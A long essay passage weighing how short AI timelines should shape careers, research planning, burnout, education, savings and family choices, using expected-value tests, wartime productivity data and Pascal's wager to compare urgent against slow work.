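In the interview with Qureshi, Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and wrote the book, describes three possible futures, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He doesn't want everyone to bet on the earliest. A senior official can use their influence now, while a new graduate has little influence yet and more to gain from preparing. He also outlines how to move into AI risk work within months, through introductory reading, a short course, a lot of networking and a project to show employers. One of the organisation's advisers thinks people from many backgrounds can make the move in three months.

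This is good advice for an experienced accountant or manager, whose skills AI safety organisations badly need, but three months may not be enough to prepare someone to lead research. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* presents a doctorate from one of the ten best machine-learning programmes as a path to becoming a research lead. Another adviser on doctorates thought that a programme's fit with the student usually matters more than anyone's median estimate of when AI will arrive.

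Short courses and fast grants have become more common, but they could be adding to long training rather than replacing it. To find out, researchers would need to ask people on short fellowships what they would otherwise have done, and check how many had turned down a doctorate. They would also need to follow these people for several years to see who became able to train others.

Dropped research is even harder to count, because a project that nobody starts leaves no record. One public example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that spent many years on AI alignment theory. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Its timelines were only part of the reason, since its leaders also thought the problem was exceptionally hard. If a treaty can give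 researchers more time, working on one may be the best way to help research that takes years.

### Doing the slow work later

The simplest reply to worries about neglecting slow work is to do urgent work now and slow work later, if there is a later. Some projects can't be sped up, which limits this plan, but less than it might seem. A nine-year project that starts in 2027 finishes in 2036. If the same people spend three years on urgent work first, it finishes in 2039. The delay makes the project too late only if transformative AI arrives between those two dates. If AI arrives in 2032, the project would have been too late anyway, and if it arrives in 2050, there is time for both.

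Ord's median date is 2038, so those three years matter for him. The loss also grows with each delay, and a field that doesn't exist in 2030 won't have students ready to join it in 2031. Forethought writes that not all work for long timelines "can be costlessly deferred to the future". But it adds that urgent research also builds a community that can move on to other problems, so people who spend three years on urgent work needn't start from nothing afterwards.

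Forethought thinks experienced people who can already reduce the risk of an AI takeover should focus on earlier arrival dates, while funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives in 2027, funders would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully, because new projects and researchers take time to get going. A funder can pay for a doctoral programme without taking any researcher away from an urgent experiment, though the programme will still need teachers.

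### What AI might speed up

A more recent reply is that AI will do the slow research itself. One example is formalising mathematical proofs, which means translating them into a language that lets a computer check every step. This used to take years for long proofs. Fifteen people spent six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem. The Chinese news site ScienceNet reported in September 2026 that a team led from Tsinghua University had used AI to formalise the same theorem and three later ones in about seven months.

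A month later, the company Axiom announced that it had formalised the entire classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Around 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude, working largely on its own, formalised that theorem in 11 days.

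The Tsinghua project shows how AI can speed up work that is hard to divide among people. Its longest chain of results, each depending on the one before, had 458 links, and running independent tasks in parallel made the work only 4.2 times faster. AI still had to follow the chain in order, but it finished each link much sooner than a person would have. In the formula at the start of this section, using faster workers changes $S$, while adding more workers does not. A project that needs 25 years of sequential human thought might take an AI far less time.

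AI may later do some kinds of slow research much faster, which weakens the case for starting them now. A thesis that takes a student from 2027 to 2032 might take a group of AI agents a few days in 2034. This argument is strongest if AI arrives late, because Forethought expects AI to improve more slowly after it reaches human level in that case. People would then have longer to use capable AI that they can still control. If AI arrives soon, they may have very little time to use it for safety research before it becomes dangerous.

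The mathematical projects were unusually suitable for AI agents, though. People had already found the proofs over several decades, and the agents had to make them precise, with a computer checking each step. Axiom still had to resolve 34 significant departures from the published arguments. It also consulted experts whose work the classification rests on, and produced a new result in group theory. Nobody has a similar check for a theory of why an AI behaves well, so researchers would have to decide how far to trust an answer from the kind of system they were worried about. The need for people who can judge such answers is a reason to keep training them even if AI does most of the research.

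AI is less likely to speed up work that depends on people getting to know each other. It can translate every message between an American and a Chinese researcher, but each still has to learn whether the other will keep a confidence against their own government's wishes. An outside tester can use AI to finish its reports in a day, but it earns a reputation for independence by publishing bad news about a powerful company and surviving the company's complaint. The chance to do that may come only once every few years. AI could also make every junior official more productive, but that would not make any of them senior, because an agency has only one head at a time.

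A crisis can speed up some of this, because frightened governments sometimes create institutions within months, but they still have to find people to run them. Coefficient Giving could commit $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, because Geoffrey Irving, an established researcher, was available to lead it. It may therefore make sense to leave some slow mathematics for AI to do later, and to start early on finding students, building relationships abroad and getting good people into junior government jobs.

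## Burnout and private sacrifices

Slow work also needs people who will still be able to do it in ten years. The World Health Organization describes *burnout* as the result of chronic workplace stress that hasn't been successfully managed. A person with burnout is exhausted, feels distant from their job or cynical about it, and becomes less effective at it. A hard two weeks before a deadline isn't burnout, because the stress is temporary.

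People who sprint because of short AI timelines have no fixed date after which they can plan to catch up on sleep and see their friends. Anna Salamon, another co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, told herself in 2009 that she needed to work hard for only about five years, or perhaps ten. She expected that by then so many others would be working on AI safety that she would hardly matter, so she thought it was fine to cut corners. She wrote in the 2022 discussion of her essay *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* that she still made up a non-negligible part of the effort.

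### What to change in an emergency

Salamon wrote the essay for people who had put parts of their lives on hold because of AI. She argues that how much to give up depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Someone with five hours to fix a problem may be right to skip sleep, but someone with a year should sleep normally tonight. People also borrow from the future when they run up credit-card debt or call in favours from friends, and they can keep up some kinds of borrowing longer than others.

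Whether a sacrifice is worthwhile also depends on how well people know what to do. If paying the mortgage will definitely save someone's home, it may be worth working long hours at a job that leaves them too tired to think. When people don't know what will solve the problem, it makes more sense to protect the abilities that help with many problems. They build these by reading widely, learning new skills and making friends, which are easy to drop when time seems short.

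Salamon said she wouldn't be too surprised if the most dangerous period was a couple of years away, or more than thirty. Her conclusion depended less on timing than on how little anyone knew about making AI safe. She suspected that, even over five years, many people who were burning themselves out would contribute at least as much by building general abilities instead. Shorter timelines alone therefore don't refute her argument, though a reliable plan would. Her argument is weaker for people whose jobs now come with a clearer plan than most did in 2022, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities before release.

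Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, replied that a high rate of burnout might be worth accepting, though he was very unsure. Some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. It might be best for them to try the longer week, even if they burn out and leave for good, especially if many others will join the field later.

Salamon said she would agree if everything depended on one engineering project and each person mattered for only a year or two. But she thought most people would become more useful with experience, and that the work needed people alert enough to notice when a project no longer made sense. Someone who doesn't meet one organisation's hiring standard can also do useful work elsewhere.

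Rob Bensinger, another commenter, liked the essay but thought some people needed to hear the opposite, that they were asking too little of themselves. He also objected to treating AI and ordinary life as separate, since parents who want their children to grow up have an ordinary reason to work on AI risk.

Long hours may not be the main cause of burnout. Ben Pace said the cases he knew of came from bad working conditions, such as heavy pressure with little power or management, or from a promise of community that turned out to be false. Salamon had heard people use the AI emergency to justify leaving bad conditions in place. If that is common, urgency can burn out even people who never chose to work long hours, because their managers think there is no time to improve conditions.

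### Communities that run on fear

Valentine, who proposed the 2028 checkpoint, worries about what years of alarm do to a whole community. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he says that frightening people into acting makes sense if their house is on fire, but if it is sinking into quicksand over several decades, frightening them leaves them exhausted and in the same danger. He thinks people burn out when a problem seems desperate and nothing they do seems to help. He also blames fear for manipulative behaviour he has seen among people working on AI risk, and admits that his own past "isn't pristine".

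His comparison depends on the timeline. Someone who expects superintelligence next year thinks the house is on fire, and their fear may be reasonable. But even reasonable fear can be a bad way to get through fifteen years of work.

Several people replied that fear wasn't what drove them. One works 50 to 70 hours a week and would work about as hard if AI were five years closer or fifteen years further away. They had burned out at times but blamed their workplace or their own psychological mistakes more than timelines. Another had eased off because of burnout and suggested that most people rest more now and sprint when AI is close. The advice excluded anyone who believes AI is less than two years away, a group that includes many more people by late 2026.

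A third participant thought hard work was more valuable now, while governments and the public were still forming their views on AI. This participant had tried working harder, expecting to burn out later, but burned out immediately, and too badly for the tradeoff to seem useful even in the short term.

### What people say about their own health

Most of the direct evidence about burnout among people who work on AI risk is personal testimony. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person describes seeking counselling after their timelines shortened by about 20 years within a few months. They compare the experience to having a terminal diagnosis that few people around them understood, and say antidepressants helped. The change also had some good effects, as they began throwing more parties for loved ones and moved their career towards AI.

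In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a writer posting as tobyj says he felt "a vague sense of impending doom most mornings" in early 2023. He thought AI might be the reason, but he also mentions the dark winter, his tendency to be anxious and uncertain funding for his project. An acquaintance who was doing a doctorate in machine learning felt lonely and "a bit crazy" because nobody in his lab took the danger seriously. A year later the acquaintance had quit and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him, so isolation may have harmed him more than the belief did.

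People who are struggling may be more likely to write about it, and people who burn out badly may leave and write nothing. A commenter on Salamon's essay asked whether the same people would have neglected themselves in any job, since many were already prone to depression. Salamon replied that a number of people had told her they became worse at hobbies and at relaxing with friends after they started worrying about AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow people from before they joined the field and compare them with others in similar jobs. Doctoral students would be a demanding comparison group because academia has its own mental health crisis, as commenters on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* point out.

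### How output changes with longer hours

In the discussion of Valentine's post, one person said that people quickly become less effective after 40 hours of work a week, and can push past that for only about 12 weeks before it backfires. Another had worked much longer hours for much longer than that, and wanted to see the evidence.

Some of the best evidence comes from the First World War. When the war began, Britain suspended its limits on working hours in arms factories, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In 1915 the government set up a committee to study the health and efficiency of munition workers. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel reanalysed the data collected by the committee's investigators.

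The main data cover about 140 women, 56 men and 15 youths who made shell parts at one large factory, mostly in 1916. Investigators recorded each group's average output and hours, which gave 122 weekly observations ranging from 24 to 72.5 hours. Pencavel fitted a curve that could change shape at 49 hours a week. He chose that point because many countries cut the working week to 48 hours soon after the war, and because it fitted the data better than the other points he tried. Below 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. Above it, each extra hour added less. Total output peaked at about 63 hours, and workers produced roughly as much in 56 hours as in 70.

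Working on Sundays also lowered output, by about 10% for the same total weekly hours. By Pencavel's estimates, people working eight hours a day for six days would produce slightly more than people working ten hours a day for seven, even though the second group would work 22 more hours.

These results don't support the claim that hours worked beyond 40 a week are wasted, but they give little reason to work 70. They are also fairly rough, because the hours weren't assigned at random and other reasonable curves peak at 64 or 67 hours. A separate study of 43 women doing heavier work found no clear falling-off, though most of them worked less than 49 hours. The output figures leave out workers who were off sick, so the harm from long hours may be larger than it looks. The results may also apply less well to researchers, whose output can depend on one good idea that might come on a day off.

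The study can't show whether long hours made people quit, because a wartime law stopped munition workers from moving to another munitions employer without permission. But Pencavel cites a survey of American arms firms in the Second World War that linked weeks of 60 hours or more with lower productivity, more absences and accidents, and higher staff turnover. This is only an association, and the war strained those workers in many other ways. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel plausibly suggests that the harm might build up because a long week tires people more and leaves them less time to recover before the next one.

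### When a sprint is worth it

Suppose a sprinter produces 1.3 units of work a year for two years, then burns out and quits for good. A steady worker produces 1 unit a year until transformative AI arrives, at the end of either year two or year ten. (A munition worker on a 40-hour week would have had to work at least 52 hours to produce 30% more.)

If AI arrives early, the sprinter has produced 2.6 units and the steady worker 2. If it arrives late, the sprinter still has 2.6 units but the steady worker has 10. Let $p$ be the chance that AI arrives early, and let a unit of work in the early world be worth $k$ times as much as a unit in the late one. Sprinting is better if

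$$2.6\,pk + 2.6(1-p) > 2\,pk + 10(1-p)$$

Collecting the terms gives

$$0.6\,pk > 7.4(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k > 12.3 \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If there is a one-in-five chance that AI arrives early, $k$ has to be more than about 49, and at even odds more than about 12. The master's degree example counted work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in the following years. That multiplier measures something slightly different from $k$, but it suggests that a ratio of 49 is extreme.

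The answer changes a great deal if the sprinter recovers:

| What the sprinter does after two years | Units produced if AI arrives late | $k$ needed at a one-in-five chance of early AI | $k$ needed at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quits for good | 2.6 | 49 | 12 |
| Takes two years off, then works steadily | 8.6 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Carries on at 80% of the steady pace | 9.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Takes one year off, then works steadily | 9.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
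| Works steadily straight away | 10.6 | any | any |

A sprinter who needs less than about seven months off produces more than the steady worker whether AI arrives early or late. But people don't know in advance how badly a sprint will affect them. Suppose that after sprinting, someone will either quit for good or go straight back to a steady pace. A one-in-four chance of quitting then lowers their expected output as much as a certain two-year break. If the chance of quitting is below 7.5%, sprinting is better however likely early AI is.

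Shlegeris's point about newcomers also lowers the threshold. Suppose the field grows by 40% a year and each person's work loses value at the same rate. The steady worker's last eight years are then worth much less, and even someone who quits for good needs a $k$ of only about 9 if the chance of early AI is one in five, or about 2.2 if it is one in two. But this assumes that ten years of experience add nothing to a person's ability. If the people who quit would have trained the newcomers, the loss is larger than calculated.

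### Leaving university

In August 2025, Forbes reported on students who had left university because of AI. One was Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. Blair became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and had no plans to return, Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*.

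Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club, made a different argument for leaving university. If AI is about to automate your career, he said, each year you spend studying leaves you one year less to work. He thought full automation of the economy was perhaps five or six years away.

If paid careers end in 2031, a student with two years of study left in 2025 would get six years of work by leaving immediately and four by finishing. The degree is then worth finishing only if it makes each working year at least 50% more valuable, which few degrees would do. If careers last until 2065, the choice is between 40 years and 38, so the degree needs to add only about 5%, and many could.

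Blair's decision is easier to defend than it looks from the headline, because she left for a job connected to the danger she feared. Someone who drops out without such a job gives up the degree without doing anything about AI. Students can often keep the option of returning by taking a leave of absence instead of withdrawing, though going back gets harder after several years of earning a salary.

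Gary Marcus told Forbes it was "extremely unlikely" that AGI would come within five years. His confidence looks much less justified now, but Blair could be right to take the danger seriously and still need a degree in 2040.

### Not saving for retirement

In 2022 an AI alignment researcher told tobyj that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need one. The reasoning is that AI will probably either kill everyone or make everyone rich, and savings are of little use in either case. Two RAND analysts made a similar choice in the 1950s.

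That leaves out futures in which life carries on much as before. Even Kokotajlo's spring 2026 forecast gave about a 10% chance that AI would not match top human experts until after 2050. Saving for retirement may be worthwhile as insurance against a small chance of being poor at 75, especially as an employer or the government often contributes.

Missed savings, unlike lost years of fertility, can be made up later by saving more. Suppose someone plans to save $10,000 a year for 30 years and earns 5% a year after inflation. If they skip the first five years, they retire with 28% less than planned, because the earliest savings have the most time to grow. To catch up, they would have to save about $13,900 a year for the remaining 25 years.

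Several people who expect AI soon still save. Commenters on tobyj's post pointed out that some American retirement accounts let savers withdraw their contributions at any time. Withdrawing investment gains early can mean extra tax and a 10% penalty, which is a risk for someone who expects to need all their money by 2030. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* mentions a suggestion to save more than usual, on the theory that share prices don't yet reflect the chance of AGI arriving soon. This helps only if the saver survives and money still matters after AGI arrives.

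Spending more now can also be sensible. Someone who thinks they have a one-in-three chance of dying within five years has good reason to visit their parents more often, even if that means saving less for their pension. Spending more becomes much riskier when they take on debts they could repay only if AI made everyone rich.

### Putting off children

Around 2016, Salamon wanted to try to have a child but decided she probably shouldn't, because she thought AI might come soon and that she could help make it safe. She talked it over with everyone she knew who seemed to understand the psychology involved, and most thought her decision was sound. When she checked again a few years later, the decision still seemed to have worked.

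She now thinks it did her serious harm. After a while she fell into "a sort of bleached out depression" and found it hard to care about anything, including the work. She had trouble seeing this at the time. She worries about people who plan to have children "after the Singularity", meaning after superintelligent AI has transformed the world, particularly if they will soon be too old to have them.

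Salamon calls this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify, and one person's depression can have many causes. But her story is an example of a private sacrifice made because of short timelines, and the expected AI did not arrive in the ten years that followed. It also suggests that a sacrifice meant to help someone's work can damage it. Bensinger said her account had moved him towards her view.

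People can reasonably choose to delay having children. Some don't want to bring a child into a world they expect to end before the child grows up, and others know they couldn't be good parents while doing a job they think is vital. Waiting three years to see what happens usually does little to reduce a 26-year-old's chance of having children, but a 39-year-old woman could lose her chance altogether, and freezing her eggs would only partly reduce that risk.

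## Whether the harms outweigh the case for urgency

The leverage wager starts from a modest chance that AI will arrive soon and concludes that people should act as if it will. The same reasoning can support restraint. If people predict that AI will arrive by 2028 and it doesn't, there is some chance that few will listen in 2040, when a warning might matter enormously, so perhaps nobody should name a date now. Philosophers have debated replies of this kind since the eighteenth century, mostly in arguments about wagering on God's existence.

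### Pascal's wager and the many-gods objection

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that people who can't tell whether God exists should bet that he does. Believers gain infinite happiness if God exists and lose little if he doesn't. An infinite reward multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so believing is the better bet however unlikely God may be.

Pascal's wager considers only one God, but Denis Diderot replied in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way," as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. This is the *many-gods objection*: Islam also promises an infinite reward, so the same reasoning supports following Islam, and nobody can follow both Islam and Christianity. Later, J. L. Mackie suggested that salvation might belong to the worshippers of Kali or Odin, and Cargile imagined a different god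 for every number, each of whom likes contemplating that number above all else.

The rival gods that cause the most trouble for Pascal's argument are those who want the opposite of what he recommends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes a "Professor's God", who rewards people for staying sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a "perverse master", who punishes anyone who bets on him. If such gods are possible, Pascal's own method also supports doubt. This is a *counter-wager*, an argument with the same form as a wager but in favour of the opposite action.

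Pascal's mistake, on this view, was to consider too few possibilities. He compared a world with God to a world without him, but the second category includes many different worlds, some with other gods. People who make the leverage wager can make the same mistake by thinking carefully about what their work would achieve if AI arrived by 2029, then assuming their choice would make no difference if it arrived later. If a small chance of high leverage can justify urgency, then the chance that urgency would cause serious harm if AI arrived later can justify restraint.

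### Why a counter-wager needs evidence

Anyone can invent a counter-wager, since any choice, even whether to get out of bed, might set off a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. A person who gave weight to every imaginable harm could never decide anything.

In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Craig Duncan describes an urn that holds a million marbles, all black except for one white one. One lottery ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and another wins only if they draw the white one. If the prize is a million dollars, everybody should want the first ticket. But if the prize is infinite happiness, the standard calculation wrongly rates the two tickets as equally good, because a millionth of infinity is still infinity.

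Duncan finds this absurd and replaces infinity with an enormous finite number, which makes the first ticket nearly a million times better than the second. To cancel out Pascal's God, a god who rewards sceptics must now be at least about as probable, whereas with infinity he only had to be possible. Duncan still thinks Pascal's wager fails, because both gods are so unlikely that nobody can tell which is more likely.

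Decisions about AI are easier in this respect because the probabilities are much larger. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks. Toby Ord's 10% chance of a short world is 100,000 times larger. People can take a chance that large seriously without assuming infinite rewards, and a merely imagined harm can't cancel it.

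An argument that acting urgently could do harm counts only as far as there is evidence for that harm. The same standard applies to arguments for urgent projects. Someone who says their newsletter might save the world if AI arrives in 2028 also needs to explain how.

### A test for urgent actions

Let $p$ be the probability of a short world. An urgent action does $G$ units of good in that world and $H$ units of harm in the long world. The action is worth taking if

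$$pG > (1-p)H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H}{G} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$G$ and $H$ both compare the action with whatever the person would otherwise have done, so $H$ includes opportunity cost as well as backfire. Both could be measured in percentage points of catastrophic risk. High leverage in a world with short timelines makes $G$ larger, so it doesn't need a separate term.

| Chance of a short world, $p$ | Largest acceptable $H/G$ | Whose forecast is roughly like this |
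|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | Ord, for transformative AI within three years |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Erdil's upper figure for runaway self-improvement within about three years |
| 0.5 | 1 | Kokotajlo, who puts the same event at more than 50% |
| 0.65 | 1.9 | The top of the November range from Kokotajlo's group for AI that beats top experts before 2028 |

If the probability of short timelines is $p = 0.2$, urgency stops being worthwhile once the harm it does if AI arrives later is a quarter as large as the good it does if AI arrives soon. At $p = 0.65$, urgency is still worthwhile when the harm is almost twice as large as the good.

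Even the lower limits allow a lot of urgent work. In his essay for Forethought, Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as usual because it will probably stay quiet. By this test, the mayor should take any precaution that would do less than a quarter as much harm in a quiet year as it would prevent in an eruption.

The formula treats every world that isn't short as long. In the earlier made-up example, the short world had a 20% chance and the long world 60%. Leaving out the remaining 20%, where AI arrives in between, raises the limit from 0.25 to 0.33. For most harms the true limit is probably between the two, because AI that arrives in six years leaves less time for damage to build up than AI that arrives in fifteen.

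A bigger problem is that people can be badly wrong about $G$. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the following 50 years. One of his models assumed that working on a problem today doesn't change how much work others do on it later. For this model he used median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, but that people could aim work at it 1.5 times as well, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives about 3.3, so extra work on early AI was roughly three times as valuable as extra work on later AI.

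His other model assumed that work attracts more work, so an early contribution keeps growing. In that model, work on later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. In the estimates he collected, one colleague thought the later problem would receive 1.4 times as much work as the early one, and another thought 30 times. That roughly twentyfold spread is slightly wider than the range of limits in the table. Two people who agree on $p$ can easily reach opposite answers because they disagree about $G$.

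### How much the future is worth if AI arrives later

The test so far assumes that preventing an AI takeover is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill question this in their research note for Forethought. Humanity could keep control of AI and still end up with a poor future, and they think the chance of that depends on when AI arrives.

The model assumes that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance of a near-best outcome. To reach one, civilisation must meet four conditions after avoiding an AI takeover. No group of fewer than 20 people can end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, can do lasting damage. Enough people must start with values that would lead somewhere good after careful reflection. Finally, that reflection must go well, and groups with different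 values must be able to strike bargains.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of clearing every hurdle, given success at the ones before. They did this for AI research becoming fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
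| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Good enough starting values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Successful reflection and bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of three to five, mainly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about people's values. But they agree that 2035 is the best of the three dates for AI research to become automated. By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much if this happens in 2035 rather than 2027, and by MacAskill's, 1.54 times as much.

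The main drawback of the 2027 future is that a sudden leap in AI makes it easier for a small group to seize power. Taylor estimates that if the United States dominates AI, the risk of a coup there is about 22% for 2027 and 10% for 2035. By 2045, China is more likely to lead in AI, which is the main drawback of that future because both researchers think extreme concentration of power is much more likely under a Chinese lead.

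If $G$ and $H$ are changes in the chance of avoiding a takeover, harm in a more valuable future counts for more. Dividing the limit by the ratio of the two futures' values adjusts for this. At $p = 0.2$, the limit falls from 0.25 to about 0.19 with Taylor's ratio and 0.16 with MacAskill's.

This adjustment depends on how long the long world is. If AI research becomes automated in 2045 instead, the future is worth only about two-thirds as much as the 2027 one by Taylor's figures, and almost exactly as much by MacAskill's. The limit would then rise to about 0.38 or barely change. (Taylor's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, which would put the higher limit nearer 0.34.)

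Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in these numbers, and Taylor calls several of hers "illegible guesses". Both at first expected later dates to lead to better futures, because the early dates seemed so chaotic, but they changed their minds after thinking about China. They say the earliest date could easily have come out best if they had made the estimates on a different day. They see their main contribution as the idea that people should consider the value of the future at all.

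The adjustment is also small compared with the effect of disagreements about $p$. Raising $p$ from Ord's 10% to 50% increases the limit ninefold, while even MacAskill's ratio lowers it by only about a third.

### Different advice for different people

These estimates are the basis for the earlier advice that experienced people should focus on early dates and funders on dates closer to 2035. If an experienced person could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035, they would have to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if it is automated in 2027 for the early date to offer more leverage. Forethought finds it plausible that many experienced people could do this.

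If AI arrives later, funders might have a long period in which to hire AIs as researchers while people can still control them. A charity that finds one AI able to do a job can run thousands of copies of it, instead of having to find good human researchers one at a time.

In a post collected in *All of Benjamin_Todd's Comments + Replies*, Todd suggested, while "spitballing", that founders of new charities prepare either for short timelines with ten times today's funding or for longer timelines with relatively scarce funding. If he is right, funders who expect AI to arrive late should probably save some of their money now.

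A third group tries to improve the future that follows if humanity keeps control, for example by making AI-assisted coups harder. Their work matters only if AI doesn't take over, which Taylor and MacAskill think is more likely if AI arrives later. They tentatively advise this group to focus on scenarios in which AI arrives around 2045. But they also expect people who now work closely with the leading AI companies to lose much of their influence by then, particularly if governments or Chinese companies are running the main projects.

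### Applying the test to the four harms

Acting on short timelines could damage credibility. In a 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt warned that if work on early AI grew too large and sounded too confident, it might look silly when AI failed to arrive on schedule. He added that this could make it harder to get attention for the more likely case, in which AI arrives late. He thought people could guard against this. Todd expects that after a big crash in the AI industry, many people would happily say how wrong the "doomers" had been.

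Suppose a campaign predicts AI by 2028 and improves the odds of a good outcome by 4 percentage points if AI arrives by then. If AI arrives later, a warning in the late 2030s would improve the odds by 20 points if people responded to it normally. When the probability of AI by 2028 is $p = 0.2$, the campaign's expected harm equals its expected benefit if the missed date reduces the later warning's benefit by 1 point, or 5%. At even odds, the reduction would have to be 4 points, or 20%.

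A 5% loss is plausible, though studies of the cry-wolf effect in weather warnings are too mixed to confirm it. A 20% loss from one missed date would be surprising. The campaign as a whole is therefore probably worthwhile for someone with short timelines, but it could go either way for someone with fairly long ones.

The date is worth assessing separately because organisers can run the campaign without it. In the one experiment that compared early and late dates, early dates won no more support for policies. If naming 2028 adds only half a point to the campaign's 4, the date reaches the limit at $p = 0.2$ once it reduces the later response by 0.6%. So the date probably isn't worth including in most campaigns aimed at the general public.

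An action that feeds a race does some of its damage in the short world, so it lowers $G$ as well as raising $H$. Suppose a new AI company improves the odds in the short world by 3 points through its safety research and worsens them by 2 points by adding competition. Its $G$ is then 1 point, and at $p = 0.2$, founding it is a mistake if it does more than a quarter of a point of harm in the long world. If the competition does more damage in the short world than the research does good, founding the company is a mistake even if AI is certain to arrive soon.

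This harm would reach the limit only if the other competitors would be less reckless without the newcomer, and the newcomer's good example were too weak to offset the pressure it adds. Both conditions could hold for someone who founds a leading AI company or persuades a government that it must beat China to superintelligence, but neither is likely to hold for an engineer who joins a testing group.

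Neglecting slow work is the harm that reaches the limit most easily, because it includes opportunity cost. Todd thinks people can get about ten times more leverage by investing in their careers, in organisations or in building a movement, and he says this can easily make up for the chance that the investment produces results too late. Suppose a year of urgent work does 3 units of good in the short world, and a year spent building an organisation would do 10 units in the long one. $H/G$ is then about 3.3, and urgent work is better only if the short world is more than 77% likely.

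However, that assumes the person never builds the organisation. If they can build it three years later and lose only 30% of its value, the ratio falls to 1, so they should do the urgent work first if a short world is more likely than not. When a short world is at least as likely as not, this harm reaches the limit only if the slow work is both unusually valuable and hard to postpone. Training a first group of research supervisors might meet both conditions, but many books and degrees probably don't, at least for someone who could take a good urgent job.

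*Burnout.* If work in the short world counts three times as much, the earlier sprint calculation gives an $H/G$ of about 4.1 for someone who works 30% harder for two years and then quits for good. That exceeds every limit in the table, and the sprint is justified only if the short world is more than 80% likely. For someone who needs only a year off after the sprint, $H/G$ is about 0.22, just under the limit at $p = 0.2$.

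The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether people recover, and there is little evidence on how often they do. The calculation also covers only work, and a person who gives up having children may lose something that matters more to them than any change in their output.

### One person and a whole community

Most of these harms grow faster than the number of people who cause them. Hardly anyone will remember if one researcher wrongly predicts that AI will arrive in 2028, but if a thousand do, newspapers will report that the whole field was wrong. Similarly, a university department can keep training students if one supervisor leaves for an urgent project, but not if all of them do.

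The benefits grow more slowly. Todd recalls that people in effective altruism typically answered in older surveys that ten times the resources would achieve about three times as much, because the first people take the best opportunities. By that estimate, benefits grow roughly with the square root of resources.

Imagine a community of 100 people, all doing slow work. If $n$ of them switch to urgent work, they do $\sqrt{n}$ units of good in the short world and $n^2/1000$ units of harm in the long one. The harm formula is invented, but it has the right shape, with one departure doing almost nothing and a mass departure doing a lot. At $p = 0.2$, these are the results:

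| People who switch | Good in the short world | Harm in the long world | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.6 | about 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | −6 |

Of the 100 people, each of the first 16 to switch improves matters, and each one after that makes matters worse. All 100 could reason correctly that if only one person is going to switch, it should be them, but forget that the other 99 are making the same calculation. To decide correctly, they need to know how many have already switched, which nobody has counted. Delaney thinks it would be interesting to analyse how much effort now goes to each timeline.

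The same calculation applies to holding back. If all 100 people stay with slow work because the urgent projects look crowded, nobody will be ready if AI arrives in 2028.

### When the harm falls

A researcher who burns out in 2028 and recovers by 2031 loses little of what matters if AI arrives in 2040. But lost trust does damage when the people who lost it next need to be believed, which will probably be in the critical period just before and during the arrival of transformative AI. A year of lost trust then could matter as much as many ordinary years, so $H$ should weight it by the leverage of that period.

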